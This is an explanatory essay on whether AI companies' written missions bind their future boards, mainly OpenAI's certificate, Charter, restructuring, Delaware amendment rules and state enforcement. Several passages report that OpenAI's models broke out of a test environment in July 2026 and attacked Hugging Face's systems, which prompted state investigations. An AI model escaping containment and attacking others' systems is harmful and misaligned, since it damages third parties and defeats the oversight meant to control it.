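# Does a charter bind a company's future board? Written missions in AI companies and how they are enforced

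## What it means for a written mission to bind a future board

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have committed themselves in writing to a public purpose, or mission. The best known is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's founders wrote the first version of this mission in 2015, when they had no products or revenue.

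Most of the directors who must now uphold OpenAI's mission joined after the founders wrote it. When OpenAI (2019) announced its first for-profit arm in March 2019, it listed eight directors. *Our structure*, OpenAI's later account of its governance, also lists eight, but only Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, appear on both lists. By October 2026 the board had grown to eleven, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company. A board like this, with mostly new members, is a reconstituted board, and it may not share the founders' worries.

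A future board will also have its own reasons and advisers. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in late 2024 OpenAI took $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured. That December, OpenAI (2024) explained that its board was consulting outside lawyers and financial advisers about a new structure. It said that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares, and that the existing arrangement did not let directors weigh the interests of the people financing the work. A director can sincerely believe that the founders misjudged what the mission would cost, and can find competent advisers who agree.

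A written mission binds a future board if someone else can make the directors follow it even when they would rather not. If they follow it only as long as they agree with it, the mission just describes what they plan to do.

### Corporations, boards and duties

A corporation is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue, and it outlives the people who set it up. Someone creates one by filing a certificate of incorporation with a US state, very often Delaware, even if the business operates elsewhere. Lawyers often call this certificate a "charter", but it is different from the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018.

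The board of directors holds the final authority over a corporation's affairs and appoints its chief executive. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the board, so a board that displeases them risks losing its seats. A nonprofit may have no shareholders. OpenAI began without them, and its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with the California attorney general, contains its original certificate of incorporation and bylaws. Under the certificate, the corporation has no stock and no members. Under the bylaws, which set the internal rules on directors, meetings and votes, the directors are the members, and only they may elect directors, remove them with or without cause, and amend the bylaws. The two documents differ on whether the corporation had members, but under either one nobody outside the board had a vote.

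Lawyers call a board that chooses its own members self-perpetuating. In 2017 OpenAI's board had three directors, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Christopher Clark, so any two of them could decide who joined and who left. This arrangement keeps out shareholders who might push for profit, but it also means that no outside voters can vote the directors out if they drift from the mission.

The certificate ranks above the bylaws, and changing it takes a further filing with the state. OpenAI's 2015 certificate sets out a charitable purpose and declares the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to it. A public statement, such as the OpenAI Charter, ranks below both documents, if it has legal force at all. The Charter says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". This sounds legal, but OpenAI published it on a website, and it may not create any duty a court would recognise.

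Fiduciary duty, in the strict sense, is a director's legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and its purpose. In an ordinary company, loyalty ultimately means pursuing returns for shareholders. In a charity, it means pursuing the charitable purpose, and the state attorney general (AG), the state's chief legal officer, represents the public whom the charity exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity".

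The public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between the two. It is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, pointed out that the public has no way to enforce this duty. Only shareholders can sue PBC directors over how they balance the two interests, and shareholders have strong financial reasons to want the balance to favour them. The signatories were arguing for one side, since they wanted to stop a restructuring, but their point matters to anyone drafting a mission, because a duty to consider the public does little for the public if neither its members nor any official can go to court to enforce it.

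### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2026

The founders incorporated OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit on 8 December 2015 and announced it three days later. OpenAI (2015) stated its goal as advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers pledged $1 billion. OpenAI later put total cash donations at about $137 million.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

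By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power it needed, so it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. In this "capped-profit" company, first-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the OpenAI Charter came first, even at the expense of their stakes. OpenAI described itself as committed "legally and personally" to the mission, but in the same passage it kept the freedom to change the structure as the world changed, and it has since done so.

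In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and soon reinstated him, which led to a largely new board. Reports of a plan to end nonprofit control came out in September 2024, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. OpenAI set out the plan on 27 December. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

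On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) dropped that plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it attributed to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The restructuring, which removed the caps on profit, closed on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general had secured conditions from the company. Writing for the board he chairs, Taylor (2025) explained in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, with the same mission for both. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors. At closing it held 26% of the company's shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

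Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted at the time that almost the same people sat on both boards. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who sat only on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can delay or halt model releases. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September 2026, became the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board.

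Both states have since taken further legal steps involving OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Delaware's Department of Justice later served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

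Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation (PBC) and has never had a nonprofit parent. Instead, it has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold stock that entitles them to elect directors.

### Amending, reinterpreting, ignoring

A board that does not want to follow its written mission can amend it, interpret it loosely, or ignore it. A safeguard against one of these does little to prevent the others.

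An amendment to the mission's text is the easiest change to see. The purpose stated in OpenAI's 2015 certificate was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, with a promise to open-source it for the public benefit "when applicable". Ten years later, Not for Private Gain quoted a different purpose from the company's certificate, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so the text had changed in between. An amendment does not always weaken a mission. The newer clause is in some ways more demanding, since it covers what AGI does to the world as well as what research OpenAI pays for.

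The wording in OpenAI's annual tax returns has changed more often. Gioino lists six successive versions in the nine returns for 2016 to 2024. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need for financial return. The 2024 return omits both the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return. A tax return cannot amend a certificate, so these edits show only how the organisation chose to describe itself. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, nonetheless warned that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety unless the mission explicitly mentions it. He is right about the mission sentence, but under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025), OpenAI Group's certificate contains a separate clause that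 requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

Web pages are even easier to change. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the founding announcement on the day of the launch. In that copy, OpenAI hopes to see AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own site, the sentence now ends "as possible". It is unknown when or why the wording changed, and it may have been an editor tidying an awkward phrase. The change required no vote or filing. A change to a certificate, by contrast, happens at a definite moment and leaves a public record, so the drafter can make it conditional on a larger majority or the consent of someone outside the board.

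Neither helps much against a board that reinterprets the mission without changing its text. OpenAI's directors have used the broad phrase "benefits all of humanity" to support opposite conclusions. In December 2024 they proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business, and in May 2025 they announced that it would keep control, both times in the name of the mission. In the December post, OpenAI wrote that it had learned to treat the mission as "a continuous objective" and no longer as the building of any single system. In the May announcement, Altman called the everyday usefulness of ChatGPT one of the most direct fulfilments of the mission he could imagine. On that reading, selling more of the product is close to the same thing as serving humanity. Not for Private Gain interpreted the purpose differently, as making sure that AGI goes well, whoever builds it. It argued that giving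 up control of the leading developer would betray that purpose, whatever the nonprofit received in return. No court had chosen between these readings when OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

Reading a written mission loosely has some merit. OpenAI's founders did not foresee in 2015 what frontier AI would cost, and a board that relied only on donations might have kept strictly to the mission but had no influence over AGI. Any text meant to last for decades has to leave some room for interpretation. But wording loose enough to allow honest adaptation also allows a board to simply change its mind, and outsiders can seldom tell which has happened. More precise wording helps. An explicit order of priority, such as the safety clause in OpenAI Group's certificate, also helps, because a court can check whether directors considered something they were forbidden to consider much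 more easily than whether they gave enough weight to humanity.

A board can ignore a written mission without amending or reinterpreting it. The OpenAI Charter, for example, promises that OpenAI will stand aside for a safer rival. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in mid-2026, and one of Delaware's conditions for the restructuring was that OpenAI Group use the Charter's principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, lists five principles that do not include the promise. The nearest thing to it is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI developers on serious safety problems before going further. The Charter's example of a typical trigger for the promise is a rival with a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI makes that estimate. OpenAI can therefore leave the promise in print indefinitely without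 acting on it, as long as it never finds that the condition has been met.

The *OpenAI Report Card* makes the broader accusation that, on board governance, OpenAI met the minimum requirements of its agreement with California but missed their intent, and that it has not put its mission ahead of profit. The report card is advocacy, and a claim about motives is hard to prove from outside. Even facts can be slow to emerge. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI maintains that it learned of its models' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If the company could miss an event of that size, an outsider checking whether it follows its mission will miss much more. The state sued under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, which a prosecutor can use even against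 a business that has no mission. Protecting a mission from neglect takes someone with access to information, a legal right to act on it and a reason to do so, and such people are harder to find than good drafting.

The safeguards also interact. A board that finds the text locked against amendment still has every incentive to read it generously, and if a court closes off the generous reading, quiet neglect remains. A drafter who spends all the effort on an unamendable clause may only be choosing the form that the failure will take. To judge whether a given mission would hold, one has to make several checks, and they are easiest in this order, since the document that contains the promise largely settles who can change it and who can enforce it:

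1. Which document holds the promise, and what legal force does that document have?
2. Who can change the text, and by what vote?
3. Who chooses the directors, and who can replace them?
4. What does the mission require of directors, and how much discretion does it leave them?
5. Who may sue when directors depart from it, and how soon must they do so?
6. Does anyone outside the board hold a veto, and would they use it?
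7. What can an attorney general do, and what have attorneys general done in earlier cases?
8. Where a state has extracted written commitments, as California and Delaware did from OpenAI in October 2025, has the company's conduct changed?

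## Which document holds the promise, and what legal force it has

A company can put the same promise in its certificate of incorporation, its bylaws, a contract, a board policy or a web page. The consequences if directors later disregard it depend mostly on which of these the company chose.

### Five places to write a mission

A promise has the most legal force in the company's certificate. A corporation has only the powers that the law and its certificate give it, so directors who act against its stated purpose act without authority, or "ultra vires". For charities, the main Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which Not for Private Gain relied on in its letter to the attorneys general. The state's Supreme Court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that clearly threatens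 those goals is contrary to the certificate, and it does not bind the corporation even if directors with no personal stake approved it. A court can therefore undo the decision as well as hold the people who made it responsible. The rule constrains an ordinary business less, because its certificate usually permits any lawful activity.

Bylaws rank below the certificate, which overrides them where the two conflict, but a court can set aside a decision that breaches them, such as an election held without proper notice. Few drafters put a mission in the bylaws, and OpenAI did not. Its 2016 bylaws deal with votes, notice and committees, and their rules on grants refer back to the "purposes expressed in this corporation's Certificate". They also require every director to comply with any conflict-of-interest policies the corporation has. This requirement gives those policies legal weight, but the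 people who write them can still change them.

If a company breaks a contract with an outsider, the outsider can claim damages or ask a court to order performance. Usually nobody else can, and the parties can change the contract by agreement, so how well it protects a mission depends on who the outsider is.

Before the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's business was a limited liability company (LLC), a form in which the owners set most of the rules by contract. Under the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of the LLCs in OpenAI's structure, duties to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Investors also accepted that the company might never make a profit. Investors have little reason to sue a company for earning too much, so the clause was most useful as a defence.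 Those who had signed it could hardly complain if the board gave up revenue for the sake of the mission.

Not for Private Gain (2025) argued in a follow-up letter in May that the same wording in the main operating agreement did more than this. The nonprofit fully managed the LLC and the attorneys general supervised the nonprofit, so in the group's view the two attorneys general could enforce the mission's priority. Either way, the protection depended on the LLC agreement, and OpenAI turned the LLC into a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

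The other counterparty is the state. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a San Francisco court hears any dispute, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Bylaws formally outrank a contract, but OpenAI's directors could amend the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws by themselves, while they need the state's consent to end the memorandum. So a mission can be safer in a lower-ranking document if the directors need someone else's agreement to change it.

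A board resolution or policy binds the company's staff, who can lose their jobs for ignoring it. It hardly binds the board, because directors can replace one resolution with another. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws barred committees from repealing a board resolution if its terms forbade that, but they put no such limit on the full board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets its powers from such a document, a unanimous written consent that the nonprofit's board gave on 15 September 2024. California's memorandum backed those powers with a contract between the nonprofit and the company.

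A public statement is the weakest of the five. If a company announces on its website what it will do some day, it normally has no legal duty to do it. However, a judge may use the statement to interpret a stronger document, and a state may sue if the statement misleads people.

### OpenAI's purpose clause and the word "safely"

The purpose stated in OpenAI's 2015 certificate is an activity, funding AI work. Its promise about open-sourcing has two qualifications, "will seek to" and "when applicable", and anyone accusing the board of a breach would have to overcome both. The clause does not mention AGI, safety or humanity. It is much firmer about money, ruling out organising the corporation "for the private gain of any person".

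The current mission sentence first appeared in the OpenAI Charter of 2018. OpenAI later added it to its certificate of incorporation, in an amended version that Not for Private Gain dates to 23 April 2020. The promise to stop competing with a safer project remained only in the Charter.

The newer clause names an outcome, so a breach would be harder to prove than under the 2015 clause. A judge can find out whether a charity spent its money on AI research, but would struggle to say whether a particular product launch made AGI more or less likely to benefit everyone.

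OpenAI's *Form 990 (2020)*, the annual return that US charities file with the Internal Revenue Service, still described the mission in the founders' language about digital intelligence, although OpenAI had amended its certificate in April of that year.

| Document | How it states the mission | Does the statement mention safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate, 2015 | Fund AI research, development and distribution | No |
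| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity; try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" | Yes |
| Amended certificate, 2020 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Not in the mission sentence |
| Tax return for 2020 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity; help the world build "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| Aestas LLC agreement, 2023 | Ensure that "safe" AGI is developed and benefits all of humanity | Yes |
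| Tax return for 2023 | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Yes |
| Tax return for 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | No |

The 2024 return, in the last row, became public in November 2025. In February 2026, the Tufts scholar Alnoor Ebrahim wrote about the missing word in The Conversation. In his view, the edits signalled that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of the safety of its products. He also pointed out that California's memorandum does not show whether the attorney general knew about the deletion.

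A charity briefly describes its mission on its tax return. It files the return to show that it still qualifies for tax exemption, and whoever prepares the return can reword the description every year. If the description differs from the certificate, the certificate governs what the directors may do.

The new wording on the return matches the mission sentence that had been in the certificate since 2020. The change may have been innocent, with somebody replacing a loose paraphrase with the official text just as two states were examining the company's governance. OpenAI may also have been glad to lose the word. The change did not alter its directors' legal position.

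A bigger problem is that OpenAI had put its references to safety in the Charter, the investor agreement and the tax returns, all of which it could revise or replace more easily than its certificate. The restructuring partly corrected this, because the certificate of OpenAI Group now contains the clause on safety and security decisions described earlier. Within a few weeks of adopting this safety duty, OpenAI also published a tax return without the word "safely", but the duty in the certificate would count for far more in court than that omission.

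The old returns could still be useful as evidence. According to Not for Private Gain, Delaware courts interpret a certificate much like a contract. They follow its plain meaning and consider outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous. California courts will consider such evidence if it supports a meaning the words could reasonably have. If a judge found "benefits all of humanity" ambiguous, years of returns containing "safe" or "safely" would help anyone arguing that safety was always part of the mission. So would the OpenAI Charter, published two years before OpenAI adopted the same sentence as its legal purpose.

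### The OpenAI Charter: is a duty to publish a duty to obey?

OpenAI said in the Charter that it feared a late-stage "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In its stop-and-assist promise it wrote "we commit", which is firm language for a company's public statement. But OpenAI made the promise to nobody in particular, so no rival could sue to enforce it. The promise also covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", a description so vague that two competing laboratories are unlikely to agree on which of them is value-aligned.

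The promise also helps show what the mission means, because a company whose mission was to build AGI would have no reason to help a competitor build it first. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) used the promise to support its reading of the mission, and added that the mission might in some circumstances require the company not to compete.

For several years the Charter also had some contractual force, through agreements with investors that ranked its principles above profit. OpenAI also relied on it in a May 2025 letter defending its restructuring to California's attorney general. In the letter, OpenAI (2025) described its mission "as stated in the Nonprofit's Charter". It also quoted the Charter's statement that the company must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, which supports the company's case for raising a great deal of money.

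That same month, Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to secure something stronger, a statement in the new company's certificate that directors and officers owe their primary fiduciary duty to the mission and the OpenAI Charter, ahead of shareholders. It noted that Delaware law allows almost any provision on directors' powers in a certificate if the provision doesn't conflict with state law, so the obstacle was getting OpenAI to agree.

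The commitments to the states are more limited than this. Paragraph 4 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General provides that OpenAI Group "will publish" the OpenAI Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". In Delaware's version, published in Delaware News (2025), the company commits to "using the principles" to carry out the mission.

The California wording is a weak basis for a duty to obey the Charter. Its only instruction is to publish the Charter, and the reference to using the principles just describes what the Charter contains. Other parts of the memorandum do give direct orders about conduct, for example that the nonprofit's directors "shall" act in furtherance of the mission. The memorandum also requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general for a list of changes, but changes to the OpenAI Charter are not on it. The list includes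 amendments to the "PBC Delaware charter", but that phrase means the certificate of incorporation. Paragraph 4 identifies the OpenAI Charter by its web address, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would break the agreement by editing the page.

However, paragraph 4 is one of the representations the attorney general relied on when he agreed not to object to the restructuring, and he reserved his rights. If OpenAI never intended to use the principles, it told the state something untrue. Delaware's wording helps an enforcer more, because there the company promised to use the principles. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not for Private Gain.

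On balance, California can enforce publication of the Charter, and Delaware has a reasonable argument that it can enforce the Charter's use. Neither state could easily make OpenAI stand aside for a rival, because the Charter lets OpenAI judge whether the time to do so has come. They could more easily challenge an open announcement that OpenAI no longer felt bound by the promise. Not for Private Gain saw similar limits in the Charter. It welcomed the concession as a renewal of the stop-and-assist promise, but added that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in OpenAI Group's certificate, which does not include it.

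OpenAI had an understandable reason to keep the promise out of its certificate. If it were there, the company could be sued over whether a competitor was safety-conscious enough, possibly at the worst moment in a race. To make such a promise enforceable, a drafter would need to say who decides whether the condition has been met, and should choose someone who doesn't work for the company.

The duty to publish prevents OpenAI from quietly deleting the promise, since anyone can check whether it is still on the website, and taking the page down would breach the memorandum. But the duty is easy to meet. In its review that September, Not for Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI "compliant" on this condition because the Charter was still online with the promise in it. The group found little public indication of how OpenAI now regarded the obligation, and asked the company to confirm in its first annual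 report that it was still committed and to describe any preparations for carrying the promise out.

### Policies the company can rewrite

AI companies put most of their detailed safety commitments in policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause if those safeguards were not ready, but Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. This was lawful because a company can change a policy it adopted for itself.

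There is a reasonable case for a change like this. A developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful competitors, and a pledge that made sense when rivals seemed likely to copy it can look reckless once they have not. But competitive pressure is exactly when a pledge to pause is supposed to matter. If a company can withdraw the pledge at that point, outsiders should have treated it from the start as a forecast of what the company would choose to do. If Anthropic had put the pledge in its certificate, changing it would have required a formal amendment and whatever votes that involved.

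OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. The framework has some influence on the company, which paused some training and evaluation work when its Astra model approached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities. But Not for Private Gain found that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, although it calls for a review at least once a year. OpenAI had also written that it would update the framework before any model reached a critical level, because it had not yet specified the safeguards for such models. It then designated Astra as critical in cyber without having made the update, though it had announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Missing a deadline in a voluntary policy has no automatic legal consequence, and the critics could do little more than report it.

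In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. A breach of it can lead to penalties under the California statute. It is the only one of the two documents that outsiders can enforce, and it is less demanding than the Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and safeguard testing, while under the newer document it "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, and the newer one mostly covers models it releases. Not for Private Gain cited this gap as a reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to the stricter text. A less suspicious explanation is that the company's lawyers followed the usual legal practice of promising as little as possible where a breach carries a penalty.

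### When a statement misleads

California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a state can use public statements and internal policies that create no legal duty themselves. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it did not follow its internal policies. On this theory, the state has to show that what OpenAI told people about its practices was untrue or misleading, but not that any policy was binding.

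The attorney general wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state has yet to prove its allegations.

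This kind of claim works much better against statements of present fact than against promises. A statement such as "We test our models in secure environments" is true or false on the day OpenAI publishes it, but a promise such as "We commit to stop competing" is misleading only if OpenAI does not mean it. Proving that would take evidence of what its leaders privately intend. The threat of such lawsuits also gives companies a reason to write vaguer statements.

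OpenAI has to keep its Charter online, which could become awkward. If its directors privately decided never to assist a rival, they would knowingly be leaving an empty promise on the website. Their safest course would then be to ask California to change paragraph 4, which would at least make the decision public.

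## Who can change the text, and by what vote

A mission in a certificate of incorporation can be changed or removed by the people who have the power to amend the certificate. Delaware makes amendment fairly easy. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a corporation amend its certificate "in any and as many respects as may be desired", and its listed examples include changes to the corporation's purposes. Who must approve an amendment depends mainly on whether the corporation has shareholders.

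### Companies with shareholders

Under section 242, the board of a company with shareholders first adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. The shareholders then vote, and the amendment needs a majority of all outstanding shares entitled to vote, so an unvoted share counts as a no. If the amendment passes, the company files it with the state. Shareholders cannot start this process, so a board that supports the mission can protect it from them by never proposing a change.

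A class of shares gets a separate vote if an amendment would adversely change its "powers, preferences, or special rights". In 2024, in litigation over Fox and Snap, the Delaware Supreme Court read that phrase to cover only rights that the certificate gives to a particular class. A purpose clause applies to the whole company, so investors who bought a special class because of the mission would probably not get a separate vote on dropping it unless the certificate grants one.

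A mission in the bylaws is less secure, because shareholders can delete it without the board's agreement. Section 109 lets shareholders amend the bylaws. The certificate may give directors the same power but cannot take it away from shareholders.

### Counting votes on a charity's board

Most Delaware charities are nonstock corporations, which have no shareholders. By default, a majority of the full governing body can amend the certificate, and nobody else votes unless the certificate requires it.

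A dispute at an American school in Taipei shows how freely such a board can change its own rules. Parents were members of the foundation that ran the school and voted for its directors. Between 2013 and 2020 the board changed the foundation's certificate and bylaws at least five times, and in 2019 it took away the parents' vote on bylaws. A parent sued. In *Randy Chen v. Taipei American School Foundation*, Zurn (2023), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, refused to dismiss his claim. She concluded that the board could not take the vote on bylaws away from members who vote for directors. The parent had a case because he was a member with a vote, and OpenAI's founding documents gave no vote to anyone outside its board.

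The OpenAI Foundation's board has eleven directors, so by default six of them can rewrite its mission. Abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no. OpenAI's 2015 certificate has no clause on amendments and sets no higher threshold. As noted earlier, the certificate rules out members, while the bylaws make the directors members, but the number needed is six either way. If the corporation has no members, section 241 applies and also requires a majority of the directors. If the directors are members, the same eleven people may have to vote twice.

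The six-vote requirement is stricter than the rule for most other board decisions. Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority of directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present can act.

| Decision by eleven directors | Fewest votes needed |
|---|---|
| Amend the certificate, including the mission | 6 |
| Pass an ordinary resolution | 4 |
| Amend the bylaws | 4 |
| Elect or remove a director | 4 |

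The 2016 bylaws capped the board at seven, so OpenAI must have changed them to seat eleven directors, and it may also have changed the voting rules these figures rely on. The amended certificate of April 2020 may also have raised the threshold for amendments, in which case six votes would no longer be enough. That certificate introduced the current mission, and five directors could have approved it if the board still had the eight members announced a year earlier.

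The founders promised that OpenAI's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in Article Third, but the board can amend that article. The amendment rules do not require money given for the old purpose to stay tied to it, though charitable trust law may.

The restructuring agreements did not clearly freeze the Foundation's mission. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit's mission would stay the same "as of the Recapitalization", which refers to one moment in October 2025. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before changing OpenAI Group's mission, but the list of changes that require notice does not mention the Foundation's certificate. However, OpenAI also promised that the two missions would be identical. If that promise still applies, the Foundation could not change its mission without also changing the company's, which would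 require notice.

### Raising the number

A certificate can require more votes than the statute does, and under section 242(b)(4) only that same larger vote can remove the requirement. Suppose OpenAI's certificate required three-quarters of its eleven directors to approve any change to the mission. Nine would have to agree, so any three could block a change. Without section 242(b)(4), six directors, a simple majority, could repeal the three-quarters rule and then change the mission.

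Directors on a self-perpetuating board can also get around a supermajority clause by changing who sits on the board. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, six directors who wanted a new mission could remove the five who did not, and then approve the change unanimously. If the clause required a fixed number of votes, say nine, the six would first need to elect three more directors who agreed. To prevent this, the clause needs to cover the removal and election of directors as well as the mission, or the certificate needs to require the consent of someone the board cannot remove.

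Some drafters try to forbid certain amendments outright. The Taipei foundation's 1971 certificate allowed any change except one "affecting the status as a non-profit organization". It is uncertain how well an absolute ban would hold up against a determined board, because Section 242(b)(4) expressly protects requirements for a larger vote but doesn't mention bans. A clause requiring a unanimous vote is nearly as strict and fits the statute better.

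The same gap affects waiting periods. A drafter might want the board to approve a new mission twice, a year apart, so that it could not change the mission to meet a fundraising deadline. But because a waiting period does not require a larger vote, the board could repeal it first unless the certificate also requires a supermajority to do so.

### Why one board cannot simply bind the next

A board cannot protect the mission from its successors by resolution, because a later board can repeal the resolution. A new board has to honour contracts such as the company's leases and loans, but Delaware courts might not hold it to a contract that takes away its power to govern.

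The leading case is *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1998. Quickturn was fighting a hostile takeover by Mentor Graphics, which also planned to replace Quickturn's directors. Quickturn's board had a "poison pill", a device that makes a takeover ruinously expensive unless the board cancels it. The board then added a term barring newly elected directors from cancelling the pill for six months if doing so would help a bidder that had supported their election.

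The court struck the term down. Under section 141(a), the board manages the corporation except where the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. Quickturn's certificate did not limit the board's authority, so the old board could not deprive the new one of a basic power, even for six months. A mission's limits on what future directors may decide therefore belong in the certificate. OpenAI Group's safety clause follows this rule. The parties put it in the company's certificate, and the memorandum with California describes it as "consistent with Section 141(a)".

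A later dispute tested whether a company could give a shareholder a contractual veto over its board. Before the investment bank Moelis & Company sold shares to the public in 2014, it agreed to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 categories of decision. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that these approval rights were invalid because they took so much of the board's authority without being in the certificate. The judge added that the company could lawfully have given the founder much the same rights by writing them into the certificate as rights of a special share.

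Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature responded within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a corporation agree with current or prospective shareholders not to take specified actions, or to take them only with someone's consent. Such an agreement still cannot contradict the certificate or do anything the certificate could not lawfully do. The new section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 judgment, holding that the agreement was at most voidable, meaning valid until someone successfully challenged it, and that the fund had waited too long to sue. The court did not decide whether the approval rights had been lawful under the old rules.

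A company can now bind its future boards by contract if the other party is a shareholder. This matters for OpenAI because the contract behind the Safety and Security Committee's powers is with the Foundation, a shareholder. Before August 2024, a lawyer for the company could have used the Moelis ruling to challenge that contract. Section 122(18) makes such a challenge much harder.

But the parties to a contract can agree to change it. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so largely the same people would be on both sides of the negotiation. The memorandum entitles California to a prompt copy of any material amendment it asks to see, but this does not give the state a veto. Section 122(18) is also of little use to a charity with no shareholders or members, because the charity has nobody to make such an agreement with.

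### Leaving public benefit status

A public benefit corporation can also give up that status. Delaware has made this easier since it created the form in 2013, mostly as a side effect of making the status easier to adopt.

| Rules from | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of each class of shares | Two-thirds |
| 2015 | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| 2020 | Majority | Majority |

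The original 90% threshold kept most established companies out, since a few indifferent shareholders could block the change by not voting. The 2015 reform fixed much of this problem. In 2020 the legislature replaced the special thresholds for adopting or dropping public benefit status with the ordinary amendment rules. Supporters of the form had reason to welcome easier entry, and investors may be more willing to let a company try it if they know the company can leave. However, a mission protected by the statute's two-thirds rule lost that protection in 2020 unless the company had written a similar rule into its certificate.

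The choice between a two-thirds rule and a majority rule matters at OpenAI Group, where the Foundation held 26% of the shares at closing and everyone else held 74%. Suppose each share had one vote and the Foundation opposed leaving public benefit status. The other shareholders would need about 90% of their combined shares to outvote it under a two-thirds rule, and about 68% under a majority rule. The Foundation could plausibly block the change under a two-thirds rule, but it would struggle to do so under a majority rule if the company's board and largest investors wanted to leave. Its percentage also shrinks whenever OpenAI Group issues shares to others.

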